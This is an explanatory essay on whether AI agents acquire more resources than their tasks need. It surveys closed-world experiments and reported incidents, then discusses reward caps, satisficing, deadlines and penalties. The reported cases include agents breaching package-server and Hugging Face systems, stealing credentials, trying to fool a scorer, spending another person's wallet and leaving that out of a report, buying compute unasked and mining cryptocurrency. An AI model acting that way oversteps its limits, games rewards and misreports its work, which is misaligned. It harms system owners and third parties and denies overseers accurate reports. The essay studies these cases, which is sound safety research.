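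## What have agents with fixed goals done inside closed worlds?

Researchers can test whether an agent takes more than it needs by building a small world, fixing the agent's goals and recording what it uses. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2017 to 2021. Their agents were small learning programs that couldn't use language, and newer systems have long been more capable. But the worlds were simple enough that we can see why each agent used what it did.

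### A robot with two joysticks

Forestier and colleagues placed a humanoid robot in front of two joysticks. The right joystick steered a toy robot that could push a tennis ball around an arena, and the ball's movement set off lights and sounds. The left joystick controlled nothing. The program treated the joysticks like any other objects, so the humanoid robot had to learn that one of them was a tool.

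The robot has a separate goal space for each of 15 objects, including its own hand, the joysticks and the ball. Each goal is a movement that the object should make during a short attempt. The robot can't control eight of the objects, but it starts without that information. To pursue a goal, the robot takes the past movement of its own that produced the closest result and tries a variation on it.

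*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017), an expanded version of the study, compares six ways of choosing what to practise. It divides the positions of each object into a grid and measures the share of cells that the robot reached. The table gives the median share, in per cent, over 6 to 23 runs of each method.

| What the robot practised | Left joystick | Right joystick | Toy robot | Ball |
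|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with the most learning progress | 22 | 18 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Objects chosen at random | 18 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| A fixed sequence of objects, from easy to hard | 26 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| The ball only | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Goals that involved all the objects at once | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random movements, with no goals | 4.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

The robot that practised only with the ball used both joysticks less than a robot moving at random. The ball had never moved, so the robot's program had almost no basis for preferring one past movement to another. Robots with more goals came across the tools by accident. While trying to move the left joystick, they moved the right one in 3.3% of attempts, and while trying to move the right one, they moved the toy robot in 23%.

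This is weaker evidence for instrumental goals than it may seem, because moving each joystick was one of the successful robots' goals. The one robot for which the joystick was purely a means practised with the ball alone, and it never learned to use the joystick.

The successful robots also practised with things that had no further use. They moved the left joystick over more of its range than the right one. In a second world, built in the video game Minecraft, agents could pick up a pickaxe, which breaks blocks, or a shovel, which does nothing. Agents guided by learning progress covered 45% of the grid with the pickaxe and 34% with the shovel.

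The search method also encouraged tool use. In a third world, a simulated arm could grab sticks and use them to move toys. The program normally varied only the part of a movement after the target object had started to move, so an arm that had learned to grab a stick usually grabbed it again. By the end of the run, the arm moved the stick in 95% of the attempts aimed at it, compared with 7% when the program varied the whole movement.

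None of these worlds could show whether an agent would stop once its goals were secure. The simulated arm's sticks and toys returned to their starting places after every attempt, so the arm could not stockpile them. The Minecraft agents were also far from mastering their goals. In a test of 1,000 goals for moving a cart, the median agent guided by learning progress reached 11% of them.

### Hide-and-seek

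In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) gave their agents a single, fixed win condition. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. A game lasts 240 steps, but during the first 96 the seekers can't move and neither team is rewarded. At each step after that, every hider receives 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Neither team is directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

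At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

Baker and colleagues expected that to be the last strategy. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box they could before building anything.

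The hiders used some boxes to build the shelter wall, but controlling the ramps and spare boxes helped them only by keeping those objects from the seekers. Once the seekers could use ramps, the shelter alone was no longer enough, so the hiders gained from controlling more objects although their goal had not changed. A maximum score limits an agent's demand for extra means only while the agent keeps succeeding, and a skilled opponent can keep lowering its chance of success.

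The hiders never reached a point where they could safely stop. Their reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the spare boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

The experiment also shows that agents can take a long time to discover a useful means. Riding a box would have helped the seekers as soon as the hiders began locking the ramps away, but the seekers took about another 270 million games to start doing it. When the program learned from much smaller batches of experience, the agents never began locking the ramps away. A short test might have ended before the agents did anything with the ramps.

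For comparison, the researchers trained other agents with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in. According to *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's own account of the work, these agents moved objects around seemingly without direction and did not build shelters. The shelters therefore seem to have come from the win condition and the competition, rather than from a general tendency to handle objects.

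### Flaws in the simulated physics

Agents could ride boxes because the simulation let them move by applying a force to themselves, whether or not they were on the ground. An agent standing on a box and gripping it could therefore push itself along and take the box with it. OpenAI admits it had not known that its environment supported some of the strategies.

Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists other examples from the company's account. Hiders exploited the way objects collide to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders would occasionally take a box and run away with it forever. Baker and colleagues prevented this with a penalty of 10 for going too far outside a square 18 metres across, so hiders could still run away but no longer gained by it.

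The designers had built the game themselves on an existing physics engine and given each agent only three kinds of action, yet they still misjudged what the agents could do with them. Language models can also find such flaws. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with deliberate loopholes, such as a way to tamper with the reward or a score that the model gives itself. Models trained on these games often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

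### Collecting keys for their own sake

The hiders' use of boxes helped them earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that kept collecting keys after extra keys had stopped helping it earn reward. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches and uses up one key to open each chest. Only opening chests earns a reward.

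During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

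Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. They suggest the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible and visit chests now and then. Keys may have been easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward, and in training this goal and the intended one led to much the same behaviour.

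*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the game with exact numbers. With 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake fetches them slightly too early but still opens about as many chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for seven keys it can't use. If each detour takes five steps and the discount factor is 0.99, a chest it opens after all seven detours is worth about 30% less than if it had gone straight there.

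An agent that correctly calculated its reward would stop at three keys. Langosco and colleagues' agent kept collecting them after its reward had reached its limit, because training had given it a habit of collecting keys without limit. The same could happen to an agent trained on tasks where more computing power always helped. It might keep acquiring machines for a task that needs only one, even if its designers had chosen a reward that stops increasing early.

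More varied training might prevent this. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right, and it ignored the coin when they moved it. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. The equivalent for keys would be to include some levels with more keys than the agent needs, but the designers would have to foresee that it might hoard them.

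### Language models as system administrators

More recent experiments use language models, which already know what servers, passwords and backups are for and don't need to learn this over millions of games. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven leading models look after a Linux computer in a sandbox, a sealed environment that imitates a real machine. Each model worked through ten tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task, and saw the results of automatic tests as it went. The sandbox kept its contents between tasks, so a tool or password saved during one task could be useful later.

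Each task has an ordinary solution that is good enough, but the model could also use the task to gain extra access. For example, a model asked to create an account that can only read the system's logs could do that and also give itself full control of the machine without a password. Azarm and colleagues count this as power-seeking, which they define as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task requires.

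The researchers ran 2,800 tasks under four conditions, varying two parts of the instructions: a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, and a statement that people would review its approach for shortcuts. Other language models judged the results. They tended to flag too much, so the researchers corrected the figures using examples that people had labelled.

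The corrected rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. When the researchers prompted models to seek power, the test detected it every time. The judges are therefore unlikely to have missed obvious cases, but this is weaker evidence that they caught subtle ones.

These rates are low for a single task, but the risk accumulates over a run. If a model sought power in 5% of its tasks and each task were independent, it would do so at least once in about 40% of ten-task runs. The tasks in a run share a conversation, though, so they probably aren't independent. If the incidents are concentrated in a few runs, the true share is lower.

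The design also limits what the low rates can show. A model that can already solve a task has little to gain from extra access, even if it is optimizing only for its score. To tell whether the models were respecting a limit or had little to gain, the researchers would need tasks that a model usually fails without such access. Other problems were more common, including specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task without doing what was intended. When a model can see the tests, gaming them may be a more direct way to a high score than acquiring anything.

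In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated agents' empowerment, meaning their influence over later events, in text games and in tasks using websites and other tools. Agents with more empowerment performed better on average. This fits the idea that control is useful for many tasks, but it doesn't show that the agents sought more control than their tasks required. A more skilful agent would score higher on both measures even if it didn't seek extra control.

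### Supplies, owners and walls

A better test of whether an agent stops would vary how much it needs. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) describes a simulated world that allows such a test. Language models use energy with every action, and they can get more from a shared battery or from a power grid that the rules forbid them to use. An agent and the shared battery each start with 30, 15 or 10 units. If an agent tapped the grid only when it started with 10, that would suggest it was responding to scarcity. If it tapped the grid just as often when it started with 30, then having enough energy would not stop it.

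The forbidden grid also adds ownership, which the older experiments lacked. The seekers' losses were the only ones that affected the hiders' reward, and no one else was there to lose anything. We therefore can't tell from the hiders' behaviour whether they would have left a box alone because somebody outside the game needed it.

A small world can also hide whether an agent would use more resources if it had them. When hiders lock all nine boxes, we can't tell whether they would have locked ninety. They couldn't earn money to buy more boxes, persuade somebody to bring one, or keep one for the next game, so any effort they made had to benefit them within 240 steps.

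Another difficulty with language models is that they may recognise a test and behave differently. Azarm and colleagues tried to make their sandbox resemble a real system and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test, though a model could suspect one without writing it down.

The barrier around a closed world can have flaws, just as the physics inside it can. The seekers' discovery about boxes got them only as far as the hiders' shelter, because all their actions took place inside the simulation. But a language model in a sandbox issues commands to a real computer, and a flaw in the sandbox could give it access to whatever that computer is connected to.

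## What have agents with fixed tasks done once they could reach real systems?

On 8 May 2026, during a training run at OpenAI, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent spent a long time looking for a way to finish, and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through an internal server meant to supply software packages.

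OpenAI describes this episode in its technical report on a much larger incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents were language models with fixed tasks and computers to work on, and OpenAI trained them by rewarding success at tasks rather than learning progress. Their behaviour is therefore evidence about agents whose competence is measured by success, but we can learn little from it about agents that choose goals by how fast they are improving.

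### Files the agents could not open

On 12 May, an agent in another training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note on the package server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, a different agent with some internet access needed the same file. When its public searches found nothing, it kept searching with a Hugging Face user's login token that was already public.

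Other agents came across the notes and added their own requests, which turned the server into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, and others were using Hugging Face users' tokens to create files there.

Without the files, an agent had almost no chance of completing the spreadsheet, so internet access could have been worth nearly the whole reward. None of the agents in these examples stopped when the ordinary methods failed. They could have reported that a file was missing, which would have been more useful to the people running the training, but that report would have earned nothing if the reward counted only completed tasks.

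### A security test with unsolved tasks

The break-in at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent must use a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agent was told to use only that vulnerability and that it would fail if it used another approach. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to measure everything its models could do.

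In late June, agents taking this test gained administrator rights over the package server. Their activity overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to part of them and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with safeguards that this test lacked.

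METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a new message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

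Most agents on the board had tasks that may have been unsolvable. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own evaluations. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. The earlier risk calculation predicts a difference in this direction, because an agent that expects to fail has little to lose.

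But the 47-fold difference probably exaggerates the effect of difficulty. An agent that solves its task leaves, while one with an unsolvable task has more time to come across the board. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part, which could also be because they had more time to find the board. If an agent had a 1% chance of finding the board in each hour, about 10% of agents would find it within ten hours and 63% within a hundred, even if all of them were equally inclined to join.

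It's also unclear how many tasks were impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. Even 30% would be about 269 tasks, more than the 198 that no model has solved. So either the estimate is too high or models have sometimes obtained correct flags in ways the designers didn't intend.

### Looking for the scorer

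OpenAI explains the attack mainly as a search for solutions to the tasks, but METR concluded that most agents were more interested in the scorer, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. METR used an AI system to sort the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack at its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
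|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent or do its share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

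The main motive for about 60% of the agents was the scorer, and for about 30% it was solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and it warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The agents didn't need any of this to get full marks. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the right flags without solving the tasks, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had not switched on.

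A maximum score limits how far an agent seeks extra means only if the agent knows when it has reached the maximum. These agents could already have scored 1 but believed they would score 0, so they thought they still had almost the whole reward to gain. They were fairly sure of this false belief, whereas Bostrom's paperclip agent would keep checking because of a small remaining doubt.

Much of what the agents collected would have been useful for almost any task. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging system, and built shared tools for using the internet. When their virtual machines began to reset without warning, some agents saved backups of their notes on the board. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of redundancy, and it appeared here even though each agent had only one flag to retrieve.

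The agent that started the board also gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. This resembles Bostrom's point about copies with the same goals, but sharing the notes could not raise the first agent's score, so its own reward doesn't explain why it shared them.

### Whether the agents stopped

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside the task, and one agent concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

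A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using Hugging Face credentials but decided not to restart or delete the company's machines. A third asked the board if it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate a real person. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what was happening, but none of these agents tried.

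One agent set up a script to gather information about the scorer and perhaps help it pass, but decided against tampering after estimating the gain and the risk. In its reasoning, it was more than 90% confident in the flag it already had. It estimated that tampering would help in less than 5% of cases and might have a more than 20% chance of ruining the attempt. It deleted the script minutes before submitting its answer. Its reasoning was close to the comparison in the earlier calculations, although its percentages were rough guesses.

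Agents with worse prospects were more willing to take such risks. They believed the scorer would reject them because their records showed that they had seen the flag too early. Other agents urged them to use their final submissions as experiments, which could reveal something about the scorer but would probably ruin the attempt. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed because it thought its own chance of success might already be close to zero. Only other agents would benefit from the information.

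Most of the attack ended at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when the runs of a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Nobody can therefore tell whether the agents would have stopped after learning how the scorer worked.

One case suggests that an agent might abandon means that turn out to be useless. A leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems would be connected to the programs that the agents had to exploit. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to abandon the attack. But its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

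OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, its security staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to end it. On 19 July, after the main attack, agents running on a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights over the package server. Access that an agent gains for one task can remain after that task ends, and agents with other tasks can then use it.

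### Paying with someone else's test money

An agent may also lack money. On 26 June, another internal OpenAI model was training on a coding assignment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*, it had to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and replace placeholder addresses with working contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The contracts were meant for Sepolia, a practice network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Putting a contract on Sepolia requires a fee in the network's own coins, even though they have no market value.

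Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* describes an agent that had no funded wallet to pay the fees for its task. It first tried to get free test coins. When that failed, it wrote a script that checked 362 addresses and found a wallet it could spend from. It used that wallet to pay the fees and finished the task.

Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes parts of the agent's reasoning that OpenAI published. The agent asked itself whether using the funds was ethical. It decided that they were "effectively abandoned", because the key to the wallet was public, and that the coins were worthless anyway. Its final report did not mention that it had spent someone else's money.

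The assignment allowed the agent to put new contracts on the network if it couldn't find existing ones, so it needed money for the fees. The wallet held just enough to pay them, and the news reports don't describe the agent collecting more. This fits an agent that wants only what its task requires. But OpenAI withheld how much the agent spent, and an agent that has just completed its assignment has little opportunity to show whether it would collect more.

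The case also raises a problem for giving harm a weight in the reward. If the penalty is w × H, where w is the weight and H is the agent's estimate of the harm, a large w makes no difference when the agent sets H to zero. The agent's reasoning suggests that it gave some weight to the wallet's owner but estimated the harm at about zero. OpenAI concluded that a model can replace the account holder's permission with its own judgment about likely harm.

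### Buying more computing power

*My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes several sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that a user had assigned fixed batches of work and told to continue until each batch was complete. When one session reached the user's subscription limit, it wrote a program that continued the work through a paid service and ran up $453 in charges in one day.

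The user had told the agent not to use ChatGPT's website but had not thought to forbid the paid service. This is one person's unverified account, but if it is accurate, it is a clear example of an agent obtaining more computing power for a fixed task. If the deadline left time to wait until the subscription allowed more work, the task did not need the purchase, which only made it finish sooner.

The user had expected the agent to ask before spending money because Claude Code, another coding agent, had always done so in the user's experience. The comparison is only an anecdote, but two agents could both benefit from more computing power on the same task and differ in whether they ask permission before paying for it.

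### Mining without a task that needed it

Alibaba reported a case in which the extra means had no clear use. Its December 2025 technical report describes ROME, a language model that researchers were training to use tools and write software. Alibaba's firewall raised alerts about the training servers, including some for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. They then compared the alert times with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

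The agent diverted graphics processors from its own training to cryptocurrency mining, although it had not been instructed to and no task required it. The behaviour set off alerts across several training runs. Alibaba's researchers described it as an instrumental side effect of training an agent to use tools.

"Instrumental" may be the wrong word for ROME's mining. Mining would be instrumental only if the coins helped the agent reach some goal of its own, and it isn't clear how ROME could have spent them or how spending them could have raised its reward. Using processors meant for training could even have slowed the training. Without a clear link between the coins and a goal, the case is better evidence that agents can take resources unexpectedly than that they take resources because these are useful for a fixed goal.

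### Rival explanations

The wallet case fits instrumental reasoning well. The agent lacked one thing, wrote out why it needed it, obtained it and used it to finish its task. The case of the missing files fits almost as well. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because METR found that many agents had no definite idea of how it would help. The agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's systems hoped that other agents' records might contain "novel exploration", even if all the attempts they recorded had failed.

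OpenAI calls the behaviour in ExploitGym reward hacking, meaning that an agent earns reward without doing the task as its designers intended. This explains the agents' goal, a higher score, but they still reasoned instrumentally, because they sought access as a means to that score. Reward hacking doesn't explain every case. The agent with the spreadsheet sought the real files to do the real task, and the coding agent paid real fees on the test network to install working contracts.

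*Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026), from security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, compares the agents to genies that grant a wish literally instead of as the wisher intended. The comparison fits the coding agent fairly well, since its assignment was to get the contracts working. It fits ExploitGym less well, because the instructions specified which vulnerability to use and the agents knew they were breaking that rule. A genie that followed the wording would have failed the impossible tasks, but the agents put the score ahead of the instructions.

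OpenAI's review of its training records supports another explanation, which is that training had rewarded the agents for getting around obstacles. In one task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent explored the system around the site, gained full control of the machine and changed the time there. In another, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Both agents received a positive reward.

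This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI says that the rewards can reinforce such behaviour. That is a reasonable explanation of the rise, but OpenAI did not report repeating the run without those rewards. The agents were also becoming more capable during training, which could by itself have made successful probing more frequent.

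Habit is another possible explanation, as with the agent that hoarded keys. The research model had learned to persist, and OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task. Persistence would explain why agents kept searching after ordinary methods failed, but not why one agent stopped to compare a gain of less than 5% with a risk of more than 20%. Some agents were evidently doing more than following a habit, at least in their written reasoning.

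Imitation could also have played a part. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack before one agent found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then climbed rapidly to more than 90%. Some agents joined a group without working out whether it would help with their own tasks. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this training carried over to the improvised board.

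Language models may also imitate people. Their training text includes accounts of hacking contests, stolen passwords and hidden mining programs, so an agent with a command line might copy the behavior they describe without calculating what it would gain. This could plausibly explain ROME's mining, but nobody has shown that it does. Neither OpenAI nor METR tested how much of the Hugging Face attack came from imitation.

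Misconfiguration contributed to several of these cases. OpenAI unintentionally gave agents tasks with missing files, used a test that contained apparently impossible tasks and let supposedly isolated agents share a server. These mistakes blocked the intended route and opened others. They don't explain why an agent took another route instead of reporting the problem. But if OpenAI had supplied the missing files, the agents would not have needed to look for them, whatever they had learned in training.

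A single cause is unlikely because the explanations overlap. Instrumental reasoning best explains why an agent needed a wallet, while the training findings help explain why it would take one without asking. At Hugging Face, the aim was to hack the reward, and agents with little to gain from the work joined in because they were cooperating with others.

### What changed under the production set-up

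After the incident, OpenAI tested how often its models would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks under different conditions. The rate could drop by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, instead of the simpler instructions it uses to test research models.

That change should have made much less difference if the task and its score alone had determined the behaviour. The result suggests that agents' willingness to seek extra access depends heavily on their instructions and the software they work through. It is still compatible with instrumental reasoning, because an agent can recognise that access would help and follow an instruction not to take it.

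OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and METR did not check them. Even if the drop is as large as OpenAI reports, its effect depends on the starting rate and the number of tasks. Behavior that fell from 10% of tasks to 0.1% would still occur in about 1,000 of every million tasks. The spread of the attack could change by more or less than a factor of 100, because one agent's discovery helped hundreds of others.

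### No basis for a general rate

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, so the 700 that joined the attack were a small minority. That fraction can't be applied to AI agents in general, because about 95% of the agents involved ran on one unusually persistent research model, without the usual safeguards, and many had tasks they could not solve. The agents also influenced one another, so their 700 decisions are much weaker evidence than 700 separate incidents would be.

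The records also have gaps. METR used AI systems to read most of them, caught some of the systems' mistakes and expects it missed others. OpenAI let METR examine unedited records, but it set the period the investigation could cover and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says it stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it needs to keep good working relationships with AI companies.

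People also hear only about the cases that someone notices and chooses to disclose. OpenAI discovered the use of the test wallet only on 25 September, three months after it happened, once the company had expanded its monitoring. Better monitoring could therefore make such behaviour appear more common even if agents did it less often. METR notes reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards, so the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI, but how common it is can't be inferred from those reports.

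To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many agents lacked a file, money or computing power, and how many of those reported the problem and stopped. They would also need to count the agents that could have finished their tasks with what they had but took more anyway. OpenAI's and METR's reports on the Hugging Face attack don't give these totals, and the published accounts of the wallet and the $453 bill each describe a single case.

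## Can a goal be written so that extra means stop paying?

Suppose an agent runs a machine in a workshop and has to deliver 10 parts a day. The machine can make 12 parts a day, but on 5% of days it breaks down and makes none. The agent could buy a second machine of the same kind, which breaks down independently of the first. On most days the agent wouldn't need the second machine.

Researchers have proposed several ways to write a goal, or the rule for pursuing it, so that the agent has no reason to buy the second machine. In 2025 and 2026, a few of them tested related rules on language models, but hardly any of these tests gave a model the chance to acquire more than its task required.

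### A cap on the reward

If the agent earns 1 for every part, one machine brings in 11.4 a day on average, and each further machine adds another 11.4. With a cap, the reward becomes

R = min(parts, 10)

The agent now earns 9.5 a day on average with one machine, 9.975 with two and 9.999 with three. The second machine adds 0.475 a day, down from 11.4, and the third adds about 0.024. Speed within the day no longer matters, because the agent gains nothing by finishing the tenth part at noon instead of at closing time. Extra means can still help with reliability, robustness and checking.

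Each machine makes either 12 parts or none, so the average capped reward is ten times the probability of making at least ten parts. Maximising this reward therefore means maximising the chance of reaching the cap. Every extra machine raises that chance a little, so the agent can always gain by adding another, just as Bostrom's paperclip agent can always run one more test.

The cap does make the agent much less willing to gamble. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI whose utility rises in proportion to its resources and which has a 50% chance of taking over. The AI values the attempt as highly as controlling half the universe, so people would have to offer it more than that to get it to cooperate. Without a cap, the workshop agent would also favor a gamble like this. If it could stake its one machine on a 50% chance of getting a hundred, it would expect 570 parts a day from the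 gamble and 11.4 from carrying on. With the cap, its expected reward would be at most 5 a day from the gamble and 9.5 from carrying on.

A designer could go further and ask for exactly ten parts, with a penalty for an eleventh. The agent would then have no reason to deliver spares in case one part was faulty. But a second machine would be as useful as before, because it could stand idle until the first broke down.

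### Accepting a plan that is good enough

Satisficing means accepting any option above a set level instead of looking for the best one. In the workshop, the agent might accept any plan for which

P(ten parts) ≥ 0.9

Running the one machine passes with a 0.95 chance of success. Buying a second passes with 0.9975, and taking over every workshop in town would pass too. The agent no longer has a reason to prefer the larger plans for their speed, reliability, robustness or extra checking, but the rule doesn't forbid them. If 95 of 100 acceptable plans involved getting more machines and the agent chose among the 100 at random, it would get more machines 95% of the time.

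A designer can reply that the agent needn't choose at random. If it first considers what it is already doing and takes the first acceptable plan, it will stop at one machine. But the restraint then comes from the order of the search, and it works only if the threshold is low enough. At a threshold of 0.99, one machine isn't good enough, so the agent has to find something more.

A satisficer could also accept a plan that hands the job to a maximiser. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this an obvious objection to satisficing, since maximising can be a very effective way to satisfice.

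*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds to language models by optimising one main objective while a model generates an answer and requiring the others only to reach an acceptable level. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation of a flawed reward, which is closer to the workshop problem than the questions its experiments address.

A stopping rule sets a threshold at which the agent stops checking. Suppose the parts an agent delivers have a 2% chance of a fault, and each inspection finds and corrects 90% of the remaining faults. If the agent is programmed to stop once the chance of a fault is below 0.5%, it inspects the parts only once, because that reduces the chance to 0.2%.

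The program can halt as soon as its estimate crosses the threshold, even if it isn't certain the estimate is right. If the designer instead rewards the agent for *knowing* that it is 99.5% sure, the agent has a reason to check its estimate, and then to check whether that check was right.

Until it reaches the threshold, the agent has as much use for extra means as a maximiser does. If there is a 1% chance that its inspection gauge is wrong, no number of inspections with that gauge will bring the doubt below 0.5%, so a better gauge becomes worth getting. An agent that could edit its own program might also gain by deleting the stopping rule, if it still ranked outcomes by the chance of ten good parts. To prevent that, the designer would have to limit the agent's actions as well as its goal.

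### Deadlines and budgets

If the reward depends only on what the agent has delivered by six o'clock today, the agent gains nothing from inspections after six or from a machine that takes three days to arrive. A goal of delivering "as soon as possible" doesn't have the same effect, because the agent could deliver the parts quickly and then keep checking indefinitely that it had delivered them.

But the workshop needs ten parts every day. If the reward covers all 250 working days of a year, the agent would have the second machine for 247 of them and could expect about 12 more successful days. The designer can remove this incentive by treating each day as a separate task, so that later results never affect the reward for earlier choices.

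*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a similar method called myopic training, which trains an agent only on outcomes within a limited time. It cites Farquhar and colleagues, who combined myopic training with feedback from an overseer. Their language-model agents avoided multi-step reward hacking, including in a programming task. The result is encouraging because buying a machine today to score better next week is also a multi-step plan, though of a different kind.

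As with the coffee robot, a deadline does little to stop the agent from using means that help immediately, such as a neighbour's idle machine. The designer could add a budget, such as "use at most one machine at a time and buy none". A budget can limit all four benefits of extra means, but only for the resources it covers. A limit on spending would not stop the agent from borrowing the neighbour's machine or persuading someone else to run it.

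A budget also gives the agent no reason to use less than it allows. If the budget allows two machines, an agent that maximises its chance of delivering ten parts will use both, even though one is enough on 95% of days.

### A price on what the agent uses

The designer can instead apply the earlier effort penalty to machines, subtracting a price λ for each one the agent uses:

score = P(ten parts) − λ × machines

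| Machines | Chance of ten parts | Score with a price of 0.01 | Score with a price of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9500 | 0.9400 | 0.9000 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.9775 | 0.8975 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.9699 | 0.8499 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per machine, the agent uses a second machine but not a third. With a penalty between 0.0475 and 0.95, it uses only one. Above 0.95, it does best to use no machines and deliver nothing.

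A penalty can limit all four benefits, because the gain from each extra machine shrinks while the penalty stays the same. But an agent penalized for machines and not for inspections would still inspect the parts indefinitely. A penalty for all energy and computing time would cover more, but like the wheeled robot's energy bonus, it would miss work that others did for the agent unless the designer measured it.

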